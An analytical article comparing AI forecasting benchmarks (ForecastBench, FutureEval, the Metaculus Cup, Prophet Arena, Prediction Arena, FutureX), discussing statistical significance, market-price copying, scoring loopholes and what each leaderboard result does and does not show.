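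The correction is necessary because, among 527 entrants with no edge, about 13 would look significantly better than the market at the usual 2.5% level in that direction. Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values and sets stricter thresholds for the smaller ones. For a single entry to pass alone, its p-value would have to be below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001. Cassi's was 0.004 and the superforecasters' was 0.017. Dominus estimated the p-values from 2,000 random resamples of each entry's questions, which can't produce a value below 0.0005, so a lone winner could not have passed however good it was. Cassi's result, though, would have failed with any number of resamples.

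Dominus argues that these two p-values don't need the correction, because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters beforehand. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited for their earlier records, but less so for Cassi. The institute named Cassi's system in July because it topped the leaderboard, and the August test used many of the same outcomes. If luck helped the system reach the top, the same luck would also improve its August result. A fair test would use Cassi's forecasts from rounds after July. Both p-values also assume that the questions are independent.

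*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, reaches a similar conclusion using a different approach. It estimates that, across 25 ForecastBench rounds, leading models added almost no information to the price from an active market, and that larger models did no better. It finds that superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round for which human forecasts are public.

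#### What resemblance to a price can show

Several of the top 30 entries are often within half a percentage point of the market price. One anonymous system, listed as red-lizard, is that close on 67% of its forecasts. Dominus warns that this doesn't prove copying. The comparison uses the due-date price, which the organisers don't show to entrants, and outside teams don't publish what they put in their prompts. A system could also come close by looking up the live price or by reasoning well from the same news. About half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where forecasters working independently may easily give the same number.

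The superforecasters also saw the price, and one wrote that the current 36% was "about right". Because everyone on this leaderboard started with the same information, the comparison between people and machines is fairer, but an absolute score is harder to interpret.

Because the two halves are weighted equally, a system can also match the superforecasters overall with no insight into market questions. If it submitted the live price on the due date for every market question, it would trail them by 3.3 index points on that half, and a 3.3-point lead on the dataset half would make up the difference. Dataset questions mostly reward looking up records and working out base rates, which the institute considers an advantage for language models. Anyone assessing whether a system can improve on a market should therefore use its adjusted market score instead of its overall score.

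Even that score is an average over very different questions. Dominus finds that entrants compare best with the market where its price is closest to 50%, and that their score relative to the market differs by an average of 0.035 between uncertain and near-certain questions. A benchmark with more uncertain questions would make the same entrants look better against the market. The superforecasters did not benefit from their mix of questions in this way, and adjusting for the mix changes their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

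### FutureEval

FutureEval compares AI systems with people who answered the same questions in the same season, so it doesn't need a chain of models to link the two. Its main tournaments run three times a year. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, and ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their track records, answered 99 of them. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, each question was open to bots for an hour and a half, and the score used the forecast in place when the question closed.

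Bots can search the web, but Metaculus hides the professionals' and other bots' forecasts from them. Some questions also appear on the main Metaculus site, where users' combined forecast would be easy to copy. In the 2024 tournaments, Metaculus had the bots answer before it revealed that forecast. A bot may still find a betting market on the same subject.

Because the window is short, a bot can gain little by waiting. But results arrive during the season while new questions are still opening, and teams may change their bots in response, for example to correct overconfidence or fix a broken search tool.

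#### Head-to-head scores

For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two sides gave to what actually happened:

Score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A positive score favours the bots. Suppose the bots forecast 60% and the professionals forecast 70%. If the event happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.6/0.7) = −15.4. If it doesn't, the score is 100 × ln(0.4/0.3) = +28.8. When 70% is the correct probability, the bots lose 2.2 points per question on average. The score on one question can easily be ten times that size, so a small average lead takes many questions to establish.

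Metaculus combines the top ten bots into one team, generally by taking the median of their forecasts, and does the same for the ten professionals. It picks the bots using only questions that the professionals didn't answer. This is a good but incomplete defence against lucky winners. Both sets of questions cover the same months, so one lucky guess about a major event could help a bot on both.

Wilson reports results for summer 2026 and earlier seasons. The summer interval below is an estimate based on the reported p-value of 0.935.

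| Season | Bots' average score per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

The professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points per question is far from significant, and the data are consistent with a lead of several points for either side. A team that said 66.7% whenever the professionals correctly said 70% would lose by about 0.26 points. Confirming even the spring gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions with the same variability, or more than 16 seasons with 99 shared questions each.

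The change since 2025 is much clearer than whether professionals or bots are now ahead. The intervals for spring 2025 and spring 2026 don't come close to overlapping. But the earliest tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, and later ones added numerical and multiple-choice questions, so the seasons aren't strictly comparable. In spring 2026 the professionals led by 2.5 points on the 63 yes-or-no questions, while the bots led by 3.5 on numerical questions. Metaculus cautions that these samples are small.

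These results answer part of Good Judgment's objection. The human forecasts are recent, and the professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. When Good Judgment replied in July, it could still cite Metaculus' earlier reports that professionals led "by a large margin", but the 2026 results no longer support that claim. However, the questions all resolve within months, and the bots may have slightly fresher news because they answer in the last hour and a half of the professionals' three days.

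Individual rankings still favour people somewhat. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Adding more bots to the team stops helping at some point. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so the near-parity applies to a selected group of strong systems.

Some bots in FutureEval could also raise their scores without knowing more than other entrants about the events they were forecasting. For questions with numerical answers, entrants submit a probability for each small range of values. Some teams noticed that certain answers, such as the number of aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, must be whole numbers, so they put all their probability on narrow spikes at those numbers. This raised their scores, and people using the website couldn't easily enter such a forecast. Metaculus now converts these questions to a format that allows only whole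 numbers. It has also limited how much probability an entrant can put on one range, according to Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*.

### The Metaculus Cup

Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular tournament for people, though they can't win prizes there (Metaculus, 2026). Entrants can revise their forecasts while a question is open, which FutureEval's main tournaments don't require. Metaculus' ordinary peer score compares each entrant with everyone else over a question's whole lifetime, so it rewards staying up to date as well as foresight. A bot can check the news every hour for months, which few people will do.

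AI systems have done very well under these conditions. Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points, ahead of a human with 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. These figures come from *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cited the Cup as a contest in which AI systems now equal or beat the best people.

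A win in the Cup is therefore good evidence of a useful forecasting service, but weaker evidence that the system has more foresight than people. Metaculus could test for foresight by also scoring everyone's forecasts at a common early date, before users can see the combined forecast. The previous Cup also had only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which is few enough for luck to decide the order of closely matched entrants.

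### Benchmarks based on markets and answers

Three other live benchmarks test related abilities. In Prophet Arena, language models receive news and prices for events on prediction markets and give probabilities. In Prediction Arena, AI agents trade on such markets and are ranked by their returns. In FutureX, agents with web search give an answer such as a name, a number or a choice from a list, instead of a probability.

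| Benchmark | Forecasts per question | Visible prices and results | Reference forecast | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, market questions | One | A price about ten days old; results between rounds | Market price on the due date | The system improved on the market, if its adjusted score is clearly below zero |
| ForecastBench, dataset questions | One for each due date, up to eight | Recent value of the series; results between rounds | Other forecasters, through estimated difficulty | The system uses records and base rates better than other entrants |
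| FutureEval | One that counts | Other entrants' forecasts hidden; results during the season | Professionals on the same questions | The system forecasts about as well as skilled people over a few months |
| Metaculus Cup | Many, through revisions | Users' combined forecast once revealed; results during the season | Other entrants | The system keeps its forecasts accurate and current |
| Prophet Arena | Several, at different times before the outcome | Market prices; results as markets resolve | Market price at the same time | The system makes good use of news and prices; an edge needs a separate comparison with the price |
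| Prediction Arena | Repeated trading decisions | Live prices and the agent's own gains and losses | Price at which the agent trades | The agent found and exploited wrong prices, if its profits are too large to be luck |
| FutureX | One | Whatever the agent finds online; results about two weeks later | None built into the score | The agent finds more correct answers than its rivals; says nothing about calibration |

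As the *TimeSeek* results showed, forecasts that a benchmark collects at several times need a separate comparison for each.

Copying the market price earns nothing when forecasters are scored on trading returns, but an adaptive trader can usually make a profit without skill by choosing how much to stake after seeing earlier results. Suppose contracts that pay a dollar cost 50 cents, and each has a 50% chance of paying out. A trader with $1,270 stakes $10, doubles the stake after every loss, and stops after the first win. It finishes $10 ahead unless it loses seven times in a row, which has a 1 in 128 chance of happening and would lose it the full $1,270. A trader with no knowledge of the events therefore makes a profit 99.2% of the time, but its average profit is zero because the rare loss cancels the $10 gains.

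An organiser who counted profitable weeks would rank this trader very highly, perhaps for years. Ranking by average return removes that advantage, but one large winning bet can still put an ignorant trader at the top. The organiser would get better evidence by scoring the agent's stated probability at each trade against the price it paid, and weighting every event equally regardless of the stake.
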